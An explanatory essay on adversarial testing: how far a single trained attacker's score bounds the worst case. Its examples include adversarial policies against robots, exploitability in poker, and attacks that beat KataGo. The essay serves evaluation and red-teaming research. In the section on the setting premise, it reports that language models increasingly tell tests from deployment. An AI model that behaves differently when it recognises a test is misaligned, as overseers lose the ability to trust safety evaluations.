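# Can one trained attacker stand in for the worst case in AI safety testing?

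## What is claimed when a system is tested against one trained attacker?

Adversarial testing measures an AI system's safety by pitting it against an opponent that tries to make it fail. The opponent can be a person, a fixed list of known attacks, or a second AI system that learns how to cause failures. Researchers have used trained opponents to test simulated robots, game-playing programs, and language models, where the practice is called automated red-teaming. When the trained opponent does little damage, evaluators often conclude that weaker opponents would do less, and therefore that the system is robust. Extending the result from the one opponent tested to a whole population of opponents requires further assumptions.

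### The vocabulary

Much of this work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the current situation. A walking robot's policy turns joint angles and speeds into motor commands. A language model is also a policy in this sense, because it takes in a conversation and produces the next piece of text.

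The system under test is the AI system whose safety the evaluator wants to measure. Many papers call it the victim. A trained attacker is a policy or model optimised to make that system fail. Papers also call it a learned adversary or an adversarial policy.

A useful test has to limit the attacker, because an attacker without limits could rewrite the system's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore asks evaluators to state a threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker class is the set of all attackers that fit the stated access, actions and budget. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines such a class exactly for attacks on a robot's senses. The attacker replaces each sensor reading, before it reaches the robot's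 policy, with a false one within a fixed distance of the true reading. The class contains every rule for choosing the false readings, and its strongest member is the rule that leaves the robot with the lowest expected total reward.

Let D(S, a) be the harm that attacker a causes to system S. The worst case is the largest value of D(S, a) over every attacker a in a given class. A test measures D for one trained attacker, and the search gap is the difference between that value and the worst case. Attackers outside the class may do more harm than the worst case within it, and that excess is the class gap. "Worst" refers only to the choice of attacker. D is usually an average over many episodes, so a rare disaster can have little effect on even the true worst-case score. In the related terms of game theory, the best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that does best against it, and exploitability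 is how much the fixed strategy loses to that response, compared with optimal play.

### The procedure

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that play simple contests against each other. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The team took a runner that other researchers had trained and froze its weights. They argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the runner also simplifies the learning problem. When two players learn at once, each one's best move changes as the other improves. A frozen runner is part of the attacker's surroundings, like the floor or gravity, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-player task.

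The attacker controlled the blocker's body and could observe the runner's actions but not its weights. At the end of each game, it received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or tie, so it learned to make the runner fail. Training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The team repeated the training from five random starting points and kept the best attacker. They then froze the attacker as well and played 1,000 games. Without ever standing up, the attacker won 86% of them, compared with 47% for an ordinary trained blocker.

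The usual score for language models is the attack success rate. This is either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which the attack works within a stated number of tries, called the attempt budget.

Gleave and colleagues found a failure, but the same procedure can also produce an attacker that achieves very little. There is a serious argument that this second result is reassuring. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An adversary that searches for the fault might find it. They argue that if a powerful adversary tries to cause a failure and cannot, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not cause one either. This argument depends heavily on how powerful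 the adversary is.

### From the score to the claim

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) bases a claim about worst-case reward on tests against trained attackers. The team trained simulated robots to keep moving while an attacker falsifies their sensor readings, and compared their method, WocaR, with an earlier one called PA-ATLA. On a two-legged walking task, both systems earned roughly 4,200 points of reward without an attacker. The team then trained 100 attackers of each learned type and reported the lowest reward each system earned against each type. Under PA-AD, an attack method that Sun and colleagues had introduced earlier, WocaR earned 2,722 points and PA-ATLA earned 2,248. The paper's introduction describes this result as "20% more worst-case reward (under the strongest attack algorithm)".

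The parenthesis makes the method clear, and a hundred attackers is a serious effort, but 2,722 is only the lowest reward that those attackers reached. The worst-case reward is the lowest that any attacker within the budget could reach. Liang and colleagues make this distinction when they criticise rival training methods. They point out that a learned attacker may never converge to the optimal one, so performance measured against it can be "overly optimistic".

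Researchers still use "worst case" to describe tests against one trained attacker. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze their trained robots, optimised a new attacker against them and reported the returns under the heading "Worst-Case Performance". They call the attacker a "newly optimized worst-case adversary", which assumes that the optimisation succeeded in finding the worst case.

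### Four premises

To get from such a score to a statement about safety in use, an evaluator needs four premises:

1. Search: the trained attacker is close to the strongest in its class.
2. Class: the class contains the opponents that matter.
3. Order: an opponent that is weaker in general does no more harm.
4. Setting: access, budget and system version will be the same in use as in the test.

The search premise can fail even when the attacker is competent and does visible damage. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker that, at every step, keeps the system from making its best available move. A stronger attacker with the same budget plans ahead and leads the system into a trap. The first attacker never finds the trap because it treats each step separately.

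The strength of an attacker that plans ahead depends heavily on how it is trained. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, ran 432 versions of the PA-AD attacker against each of six defended systems, varying only training settings such as the learning rate. The 5% of settings that hurt one system most had little overlap with the 5% that hurt another most, so an evaluator who borrows settings from an earlier paper may unknowingly use a poor attacker. A proper search takes a lot of computation because each system needs its own attackers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a full sweep of learned attackers at about 1,382 processor-hours for one defence in one environment.

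The class premise is a judgement about the world, and training the attacker cannot establish it. Much of the research on robot policies lets the attacker alter sensor readings by small amounts. Gleave and colleagues object that real attackers usually have no such access. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels. Their blocker worked only by moving its body, so a test limited to small sensor errors would have excluded it. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change class is a poor match for real threats, but defend it because it is precise enough to study and a system that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That defence does not justify assuming that a system that passes the test would also withstand a wider class of attacks.

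One version of the order premise is sound. Carlini and colleagues note that a system robust against attackers who know everything about it is also robust against attackers who do not. An attacker who can see the weights can do anything that an attacker who can't see them can do, so the larger class contains the smaller. But this compares the worst cases of the two classes, so it doesn't show which of two particular attackers is more skilled. In the Atari game BankHeist, Liang and colleagues compared PA-AD with a much simpler attack that treats each moment separately. Against a defended player, the simple attack had little effect, leaving 1,176 points where PA-AD left 489. Against an undefended player, the simple attack did more damage, leaving no points where PA-AD left 102. A more striking reversal occurs in Go, where attackers that lose to human amateurs have beaten superhuman programs.

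Evaluators rely on the order premise mostly when they cannot establish the search premise. If the trained attacker were the strongest in its class against this particular system, no other attacker in that class could do more harm, and general ability would not matter.

The setting premise matters because small changes in the conditions can change the score a lot. A walking robot that Andam and colleagues trained with their own defence scored about 3,190 points when the attacker could shift its readings by up to 0.05, but about 910 when the limit was 0.1. The version of the system also matters. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the successful blocker, that blocker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. A new blocker, trained against the new runner, then won at least as often as the first one had. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI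 Safety Report*, warn that language models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks the setting premise even if its weights are unchanged.

### Two systems and three attackers

An invented example shows how a reasonable choice of attacker can go wrong. An evaluator has two systems, X and Y, and three attack methods, and trains each method from scratch against each system. The figures are the percentages of episodes that end in serious failure.

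| Attack method | System X | System Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 45 | 30 | 37.5 |
| C | 5 | 90 | 47.5 |
| Worst of the three | 60 | 90 | |

Method A is the strongest on average, so an evaluator who can run only one method would sensibly pick it. The test then favours Y, which fails in 40% of episodes, compared with 60% for X. Method B fits the order premise because it is weaker than A both on average and against each system. Method C is also weaker than A on average and rarely makes X fail, but it has found a fault in Y that A misses. Running A for more episodes would measure Y's 40% failure rate more precisely but would not reveal that fault.

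The results of Liang and colleagues come close to this case. On a one-legged hopping task, they tested six systems against PA-AD and an older learned attack, SA-RL, with the same limit on sensor changes. The systems averaged about 1,460 points of reward under PA-AD and 1,520 under SA-RL, so PA-AD was narrowly the stronger attack overall. But one of the systems, PA-ATLA, scored 2,521 under PA-AD and only 1,529 under SA-RL. Since both methods search the same class of attacks, the worst case for PA-ATLA is at least some 990 points lower than PA-AD's result. The reported standard deviations are around 300, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. PA-ATLA leads a rival defence called RADIAL by 1,082 points when only PA-AD is used, but by just 90 when each system is given the lower of its two scores. SA-RL also did more harm than PA-AD to WocaR, the paper's own system.

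Averaging over many attackers can still hide the worst case. When Andam and colleagues ranked five systems by their mean or median reward across 432 attackers, the top-ranked system failed catastrophically against some of those attackers, while another of the five had no such failures. They recommend looking at the lowest reward, or at the average over the worst few per cent of attackers.

### Finding a failure and finding none

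A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one. The blocker won 86% of its games, which showed that the runner had a weakness, and no later experiment with a different blocker could change that. If an attacker fails, the system may have few weaknesses, or it may have weaknesses that this attacker cannot find. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack in the class succeeds.

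In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tried to determine which of the two explanations applied to several published defences of image classifiers. One defence, PixelDefend, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used. Another, which trains the classifier on attacked images, kept 47%, so PixelDefend looked clearly better. A different attack method, under the same limits on changes to the image, then cut PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10% and barely changed the other's. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, whenever a system scores well, whether the test would have detected failures if the system had them.

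## What does a trained attacker's score prove about the worst case?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect training to find the strongest attacker. Freezing the system under test leaves the attacker with a single-player task, and Gleave and colleagues derive this by folding the system's choices into the rules of the environment. Let T(s′ | s, a, v) be the chance of moving from situation s to s′ when the attacker does a and the system does v, and let π(v | s) be the chance that the frozen system does v. The attacker then faces these rules:

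T′(s′ | s, a) = Σᵥ π(v | s) × T(s′ | s, a, v)

The sum runs over everything the system might do, so the formula no longer contains a second player. The attacker's problem is now a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy, and in small ones simple learning algorithms provably converge to it, given enough experience. The attacker can learn the consequences of its actions by playing, so it does not need to know the formula.

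Sun and colleagues prove a matching result for attackers that falsify a robot's sensor readings. Against a fixed system, a strongest attacker always exists, and finding it is a reinforcement-learning problem. They say an attack method has an "optimal formulation" if every solution of its training objective is a strongest attacker. The learned attacks SA-RL and PA-AD meet this definition, but they prove that four families of hand-designed attacks can miss the strongest attacker even when run perfectly.

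An evaluator who uses a method with an optimal formulation is therefore in a much better position than one who relies on guesswork. The strongest attacker exists, the objective identifies it, and a general-purpose learning method can approach it. But a particular training run may still not find it. When the system's input is an image, SA-RL has to choose an entire false image at every step, which Sun and colleagues found intractable. PA-AD makes the problem smaller by learning only the direction in which to push the system's probabilities over its actions (an Atari game has at most 18). A separate calculation then looks for the false image that pushes them furthest in that direction. This simplification loses nothing in theory, because some strongest attacker always pushes as far as the limit allows. But the learned part is still a neural network, and its results depend on training settings,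 as Andam and colleagues found with their 432 versions.

### Best response, NashConv and exploitability

Game theory has exact definitions for the quantities that the evaluator wants. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses. Let u₁(s₁, s₂) be player 1's average winnings when the players use strategies s₁ and s₂, and let u₂ = −u₁ be player 2's. A best response to s₂, written b₁, is any strategy that makes u₁(b₁, s₂) as large as possible, and b₂ is likewise a best response to s₁. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching. NashConv measures how far they are from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain:

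NashConv = [u₁(b₁, s₂) − u₁(s₁, s₂)] + [u₂(s₁, b₂) − u₂(s₁, s₂)]

The game is zero-sum, so the subtracted terms cancel, leaving u₁(b₁, s₂) + u₂(s₁, b₂). Exploitability is half of NashConv. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes exploitability as the average return of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. If exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better than tie on average.

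Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average of 0.1 points per game. No strategy does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses an average of 0.1 points per game. An evaluator who tested the player only against the opponent who always plays rock would find no weakness.

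Averaging over both seats matters because one seat may be better than the other. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that the dealer has a significant advantage in two-player limit poker, so even a perfect player loses on average from the other seat. Exploitability for a single seat is therefore measured relative to the result that optimal play would achieve from that seat. The harm score D(S, a) usually has no such correction. Some blockers would stop even an ideal runner some of the time, so a runner's worst-case failure rate depends on both its own faults and the difficulty of the task.

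### Why the score is only a lower bound

Let A be the attacker class, W(A) the worst case within it, and â the trained attacker. The proof takes two lines:

1. Since â belongs to A, D(S, â) is one of the values whose maximum is W(A).
2. A maximum is at least as large as each of its values, so D(S, â) ≤ W(A).

The trained attacker's score equals the worst case only if the attacker, â, is a best response to the system. The proof doesn't depend on the training method, the computing budget or the attacker's skill, so improving any of these can raise the lower bound but cannot make it an upper bound. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every attacker in the class.

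An evaluator can run several attackers and keep the highest score, because each score is a valid lower bound on the worst case. The score is still only a bound when developers train against it. *ApproxED* (2023) presents methods that learn approximate best responses and then adjust the players' strategies to reduce the exploitability those responses reveal. These methods beat earlier ones on a range of games, but in principle a learned attacker's winnings can fall while the true worst case stays the same.

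Evaluators also have only a limited number of episodes in which to measure D(S, â). Let M be the measured score, and let B be the wider class of attackers that could turn up in use. The total shortfall then splits into three parts:

W(B) − M = [W(B) − W(A)] + [W(A) − D(S, â)] + [D(S, â) − M]

These are the class gap, the search gap and the sampling error. The two gaps are never negative, but the sampling error can have either sign, so a lucky run can score above the attacker's true average. Sampling error is the easiest of the three to control, because playing more episodes shrinks it. For the blocker that won 86% of 1,000 games, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

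When an evaluator picks the best of many attackers, the winner's score may be partly due to luck. Rudolph and colleagues guarded against the same problem when they compared training methods for game-playing programs. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then retrained the best five with ten new random seeds and reported those results separately. An evaluator can similarly choose an attacker on one set of episodes and score it on another.

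### Exact answers and where they stop

In a small enough game, a computer can find the attacker's best response exactly, which removes the search gap. It works backward from the end of the game. At each of the attacker's moves, it keeps the option with the highest value. At each of the system's moves, and each time a card is dealt by chance, it averages over the possible outcomes using their known probabilities. In poker, the attacker cannot see the other player's cards, so the computer must choose one action for all the situations that look the same to the attacker, weighting each situation by how likely the system is to be in it.

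The standard method of calculating a best response visits every state of the game once. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) estimated that examining them at three billion a second would take ten years. They cut the work by reusing calculations between hands that look the same to the opponent, comparing hands by rank instead of pair by pair, and treating equivalent suits as one. The remaining calculation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

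They used it to measure the worst-case losses of programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat another entrant, Hyperborean, by only 3 of these units per game, but a best response would win 300 per game from Rockhopper and 135 from Hyperborean. A program that folds every hand loses 750. Results against the other entrants had barely indicated the difference in worst-case loss.

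Johanson and colleagues also found that a poker strategy can become safer against a limited class of opponents while becoming more vulnerable to opponents outside it. Poker programs of that period solved a simplified game that treated similar hands as the same, then used the solution in real poker. As the solver ran longer, the strategy became steadily harder to exploit in the simplified game. In the full game, where opponents can tell all the hands apart, its exploitability fell quickly and then rose slowly and steadily. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting.

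Faster hardware has not greatly increased the size of games for which exploitability can be calculated exactly. Rudolph and colleagues wrote exact calculations for five games, including a version of Liar's Dice in which each player rolls two five-sided dice. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states (situations as they appear to one player), and the calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses exact exploitability for mid-sized games and head-to-head matches for large ones.

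No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ for the limit game. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Savings by factors of 20 or 100, like those Johanson and colleagues achieved, make no real difference at that scale. Language models are even further out of reach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token messages, not counting the model's replies.

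### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tests no-limit poker programs with an attacker called local best response (LBR), which takes little computation, instead of calculating the exact worst case. LBR requires access to the probability that the program under test would take each action with any given hand. At the start, LBR treats all of the program's possible two-card hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have taken that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the exact probability of every hidden hand.

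LBR then looks one move ahead. For each bet it considers, it calculates the chance f that the opponent folds. It also calculates the chance w of winning if the opponent stays in, by dealing out every possible set of remaining cards. If c is the amount that LBR must add just to stay in the hand, the value of betting a further b chips is:

U(b) = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + b) − (1 − w) × (c + b)]

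The formula assumes that nobody bets again after this move. LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is positive. The assumption is often wrong, but the resulting bound is still valid. LBR plays legal poker, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of a best response.

This crude attacker exposed serious weaknesses, a finding that no better attacker could overturn. The leading programs in the 2016 competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. But LBR won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of the four competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, including the second- and third-placed entrants of 2016. Each program would have lost at most a quarter as much by folding every hand.

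The ranking of the programs is less certain. Lisý and Bowling describe a program called Act1 as the least exploitable in their experiments, because LBR won at most 3,302 per hand from it and 4,020 from Slumbot. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so a better attacker might reverse their order.

The results measure both gaps for one further program, which distinguished every combination of cards but had solved the game for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Against an attacker limited to the same four actions, the exact best response wins 90 per hand. LBR lost 536 with those actions, so the search gap was 626. An evaluator with only the LBR result would have seen the program win comfortably. Lisý and Bowling then gave LBR a choice of 56 betting options, and it won 2,403. The program had no prepared reply to unfamiliar bet sizes, so it treated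 each one as the closest size in its solution. The class gap between the four actions and all legal bets was at least about 2,300. The 95% margins on both LBR results were 87, much smaller than either gap.

### A learned best response

LBR depends on poker rules of thumb, and its results vary widely with the bets that the evaluator allows. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the rules of thumb with learning. Their attacker, ISMCTS-BR, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. It works as follows:

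1. Calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given the system's policy and its actions so far, and draw one at random.
2. Play forward from the current position. On the attacker's turns, favour moves that have scored well or that the search has rarely tried. On the system's turns, take the move from the system's own policy.
3. At the first position that the search has not seen before, use the network to estimate the final reward, and update the value of every move on the path that led there.
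4. After a fixed number of these simulations, choose a move according to how often the search visited each one.
5. After complete games, adjust the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual results and its suggested moves closer to the ones that the search preferred.

In games without hidden information, such as chess and Go, the attacker has nothing to draw in step 1. Using an approximation of the system's policy in step 2 weakens the attack, but the bound remains valid as long as the final scoring uses the real system. Each experiment needed roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and four more to train the network.

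Timbers and colleagues first checked the method on limit hold'em, where exact answers exist, against players that ignore their cards. The figures are NashConv values in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the brackets show each figure as a share of the exact value.

| Player under test | Exact best response | ISMCTS-BR | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
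| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
| Acts at random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

LBR does so well against the player that always calls because it assumes nobody bets again, and that player never does. The assumption is badly wrong against random play, where LBR misses more than a third of the available winnings.

An earlier version of the paper, *Approximate exploitability* (2020), reported different results for the learned attacker. It won 1.61 big blinds from the player that always calls, 69% of the exact 2.33, and 8.71 from the random player, 99% of the exact 8.80. (The 2020 version calls the game no-limit in a heading and limit in the table's caption. It must be limit, because Johanson and colleagues' exact exploitability for always calling in the limit game is 1.163 big blinds, and NashConv is twice that, or 2.33.) Between the two versions, the attacker's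 share of the exact value rose by 28 percentage points against the player that always calls and fell by 9 against the random player. Neither player could have changed, since one always calls and the other plays at random, so the whole difference came from the attacker. We can see this only because the exact values are known.

The method did well in other small games. In Leduc poker, a miniature version with a six-card deck, *BluffJAX* (2026) puts the exact exploitability of random play at 2.37, and ISMCTS-BR captured 98% of the available value. Timbers and colleagues also tested it in Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and on small maps of Scotland Yard, a pursuit board game. In those two games, they trained the opponents with CFR+, an algorithm that moves towards equilibrium over many iterations, but stopped after ten so that the opponents would still have weaknesses. ISMCTS-BR found between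 95% and nearly 100% of the exact value.

All these opponents have plenty of weaknesses to exploit. Timbers and colleagues note that as exploitability approaches zero, small absolute errors become large percentages, so the high shares do not carry over to a nearly optimal player. In large games, the method can fall short even against a very weak opponent. In chess, against an opponent that moves at random, ISMCTS-BR took only 90% of the reward that a perfect attacker would presumably get. Against a reproduction of Slumbot, it won 1,259 per hand, whereas LBR had already won 4,020 per hand from the original by staying passive for the first two betting rounds.

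The Go results show how large a search gap can be in a system that people regard as strong. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker, ISMCTS-BR, against two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. It won roughly 20% of its games against one and 40% against the other. They then started the attacker's training against an AlphaZero that ran one search simulation per move, and raised the number through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 to the full 800. After this training, the attacker won around 90% of its games. An evaluator who stopped at the earlier results would have underestimated the worst case by at least 50 percentage points, and would probably have concluded that one version was twice as vulnerable as the other.

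### Is the effort of finding an exploit a better measure?

In the 2020 version of the paper, Timbers and colleagues argue that the exact worst case is the wrong measure for chess or Go. These games involve no chance and end in a win, a loss or sometimes a draw. If a program always plays the same way and loses to even one sequence of moves, a best response can win every game by repeating that sequence. A program that loses only to one long and brilliant line therefore gets the same worst-case score as a program that always resigns. The researchers propose looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

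The 2022 version illustrates this with two Leduc poker players that have almost the same exact exploitability. A player that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a CFR+ player stopped after seven iterations has an exploitability of 1.01. But the training curves show that ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ player. Johanson and colleagues had made a related point about their own exact figures, that an opponent who does not know a program's complete strategy in advance is unlikely to win the full amount from it.

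The attacker's effort is worth reporting because real attackers have limited time and access. An evaluator can account for these limits by restricting the attacker class, for example to attackers that train on fewer than a million games. Within that class, the brilliant-line program and the one that resigns can have different worst cases, even if both lose every game to an unlimited attacker.

But measuring effort with one trained attacker can make a system look safer than it is, just as measuring harm can. If ISMCTS-BR needs a million games to find an exploit, another method could need far fewer, so the measured effort is only an upper bound on the least effort required. In Go, the slow progress of the attacker trained without a curriculum would have suggested that AlphaZero was hard to exploit, when much of the difficulty came from the order of training. The measurement also includes the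 effort of discovering an exploit, which can be much greater than the effort of using one that somebody else has already found.

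## Can a weaker opponent do more damage than the attacker used in the test?

The order premise is that an opponent weaker than the trained attacker will do no more harm. Whether this is true depends on what "weaker" means. An opponent may be less skilled in general, like a Go player with a low rating. It may have fewer permitted actions, like a poker player who can call but never raise. It may also have less computation or less access to the system, such as fewer attempts or no private copy of the model to practise on. If the attacker in the test is the best possible, the premise must be true for opponents with fewer actions, less computation or less access, but it may not be true for opponents with less general skill.

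### When the order must hold

Suppose that the trained attacker, â, comes from a class A, and that the weaker opponent, a, comes from a smaller class contained in A. Some member of A can do anything that the weaker opponent can do, so a cannot exceed the worst case W(A). Let g be the search gap, W(A) − D(S, â). Then:

D(S, a) ≤ W(A) = D(S, â) + g

A weaker opponent can do more harm than the trained attacker, but the difference is at most the search gap, g. If the trained attacker is a best response, g is zero and no weaker opponent can do more harm.

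This argument assumes that the stronger attacker can imitate the weaker one, and that it optimises well enough to do so whenever imitation causes the most harm. One trained attacker usually meets only the first condition. It could have learned the weaker opponent's strategy, but training left it with a single strategy of its own. Similarly, a chess grandmaster can play a beginner's opening but normally doesn't, so testing a chess program against a grandmaster will normally miss a fault that only beginners' openings expose.

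The inequality also implies that when an opponent from the smaller class does more harm than the trained attacker, the search gap is at least the difference in harm. Testers can therefore use a restricted attacker that takes fewer resources to find a minimum for how much harm the trained attacker missed.

This argument does not apply to general skill, because general skill is an average over many opponents, while D(S, a) is a result against one system. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random with equal probability has zero exploitability, because nobody can beat this player on average. But the player also only breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock. A player who always plays paper is much easier to beat but wins every game against the opponent who always plays rock.

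Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in *Approximate exploitability*. In Leduc poker, they matched a close to unbeatable player, trained for 1,000 iterations of CFR+, against a much weaker player trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The CFR+ player won 0.72 points per game, while an exact best response would have won 2.39 and their learned attacker won 2.23. In Liar's Dice, the CFR+ player won about 0.66 of a possible 0.79. An evaluator who used the CFR+ player as the attacker would therefore have found less than a third of the weakness in Leduc poker, but most of it in Liar's Dice.

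### Opponents that no ranking can order

A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In a transitive game, a single list ranks all the players. Rock-paper-scissors, the standard example of a non-transitive game, has no such ranking because paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper.

Most real games are a mixture, and some simple algebra separates the two parts. For a group of players, let P(i, j) be player i's average score against player j, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Let r(i) be player i's average score against the whole group, including a score of zero against itself. Then:

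P(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j)

The difference r(i) − r(j) is the result the ratings predict, and c(i, j) is the part they miss. The ratings predict every result if c is always zero, but in rock-paper-scissors all three ratings are zero, so c accounts for every result. The order premise, in the sense of general skill, assumes that c is small for the system under test against every opponent it will meet.

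*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes two lines of research on when that assumption is reasonable. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) showed that self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, may never settle on a strategy in a non-transitive game. A program learning rock-paper-scissors this way could move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version every time without becoming any harder to beat. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players become more skilled. On that view, cycles are mainly a problem for beginners, and ratings should predict the results of matches involving an expert program.

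### A blocker that wins by lying down

Gleave and colleagues trained a humanoid blocker that beat the runner without standing up, but it had not become better at blocking. To find out how it won, they "masked" the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value, so that it could no longer react to anything the blocker did.

Masking the runner's view of its opponent raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. But it protected the runner against the trained attacker, which had been winning by putting its body in positions that caused the runner's policy to choose bad movements. The trained attacker was therefore the more dangerous opponent only when the runner could see it.

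The attack worked less well in a sumo contest, where a player who falls over loses at once. The attacker could not lie down, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three opponents tested fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary trained opponents won. The rules prevented the strangest behaviour, and general competence mattered more.

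These robots were far from expert, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker in such an environment can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. If Czarnecki and colleagues are right about skill, a superhuman program should be much harder to defeat in this way.

### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It had trained by self-play for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. Go is also a contest between two players, so self-play should already have exposed any weakness that was easy to find.

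The most skilled opponent available for testing KataGo was KataGo itself, but that test would have shown very little. When Wang and colleagues later matched KataGo against a slightly modified copy, the copy won 456 of 1,000 games without look-ahead and 461 of 1,000 when both looked ahead before each move.

Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position it liked, but it could not read the network's weights. It was thus poor in skill and rich in access. The training worked as follows:

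1. The attacker starts with random weights. Wang and colleagues wanted it to explore for weaknesses instead of starting as a copy of a good Go player.
2. It plays against a fixed version of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so that it does not learn to imitate KataGo.
3. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary self-play program would assume that the opponent thinks as it does.
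4. Once its win rate passes a threshold, it moves on to a stronger KataGo. The team first used later versions from KataGo's published training history, then let KataGo search more positions per move.

The first successful attacker took 20.4 processor-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The attack exploits the scoring rules used in computer Go, under which the game ends when both players pass. The attacker builds a small territory in one corner and scatters stones through the much larger area that KataGo surrounds. KataGo passes as though that area were safely its own, the attacker passes too, and the scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring the area.

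The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and repeated the attack. The new attacker exploited a different weakness, luring KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The weakness also persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

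Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat, so they must be exploiting a specific fault in KataGo. Wang and colleagues regard the losses as important evidence about what they had found, because a more efficient training method might have produced a better Go player than KataGo, which they would hesitate to call an attack.

The ratings formula shows how badly a ranking fails here. Suppose that KataGo wins every game against an amateur and that the amateur wins every game against the attacker. If the attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, its score against KataGo is 0.97 − 0.03, or 0.94. The ratings are then 0.02 for KataGo, 0 for the amateur and −0.02 for the attacker. They predict that the attacker will score −0.04 against KataGo, a narrow loss. The cyclic part accounts for the 0.98 difference between the predicted and actual scores.

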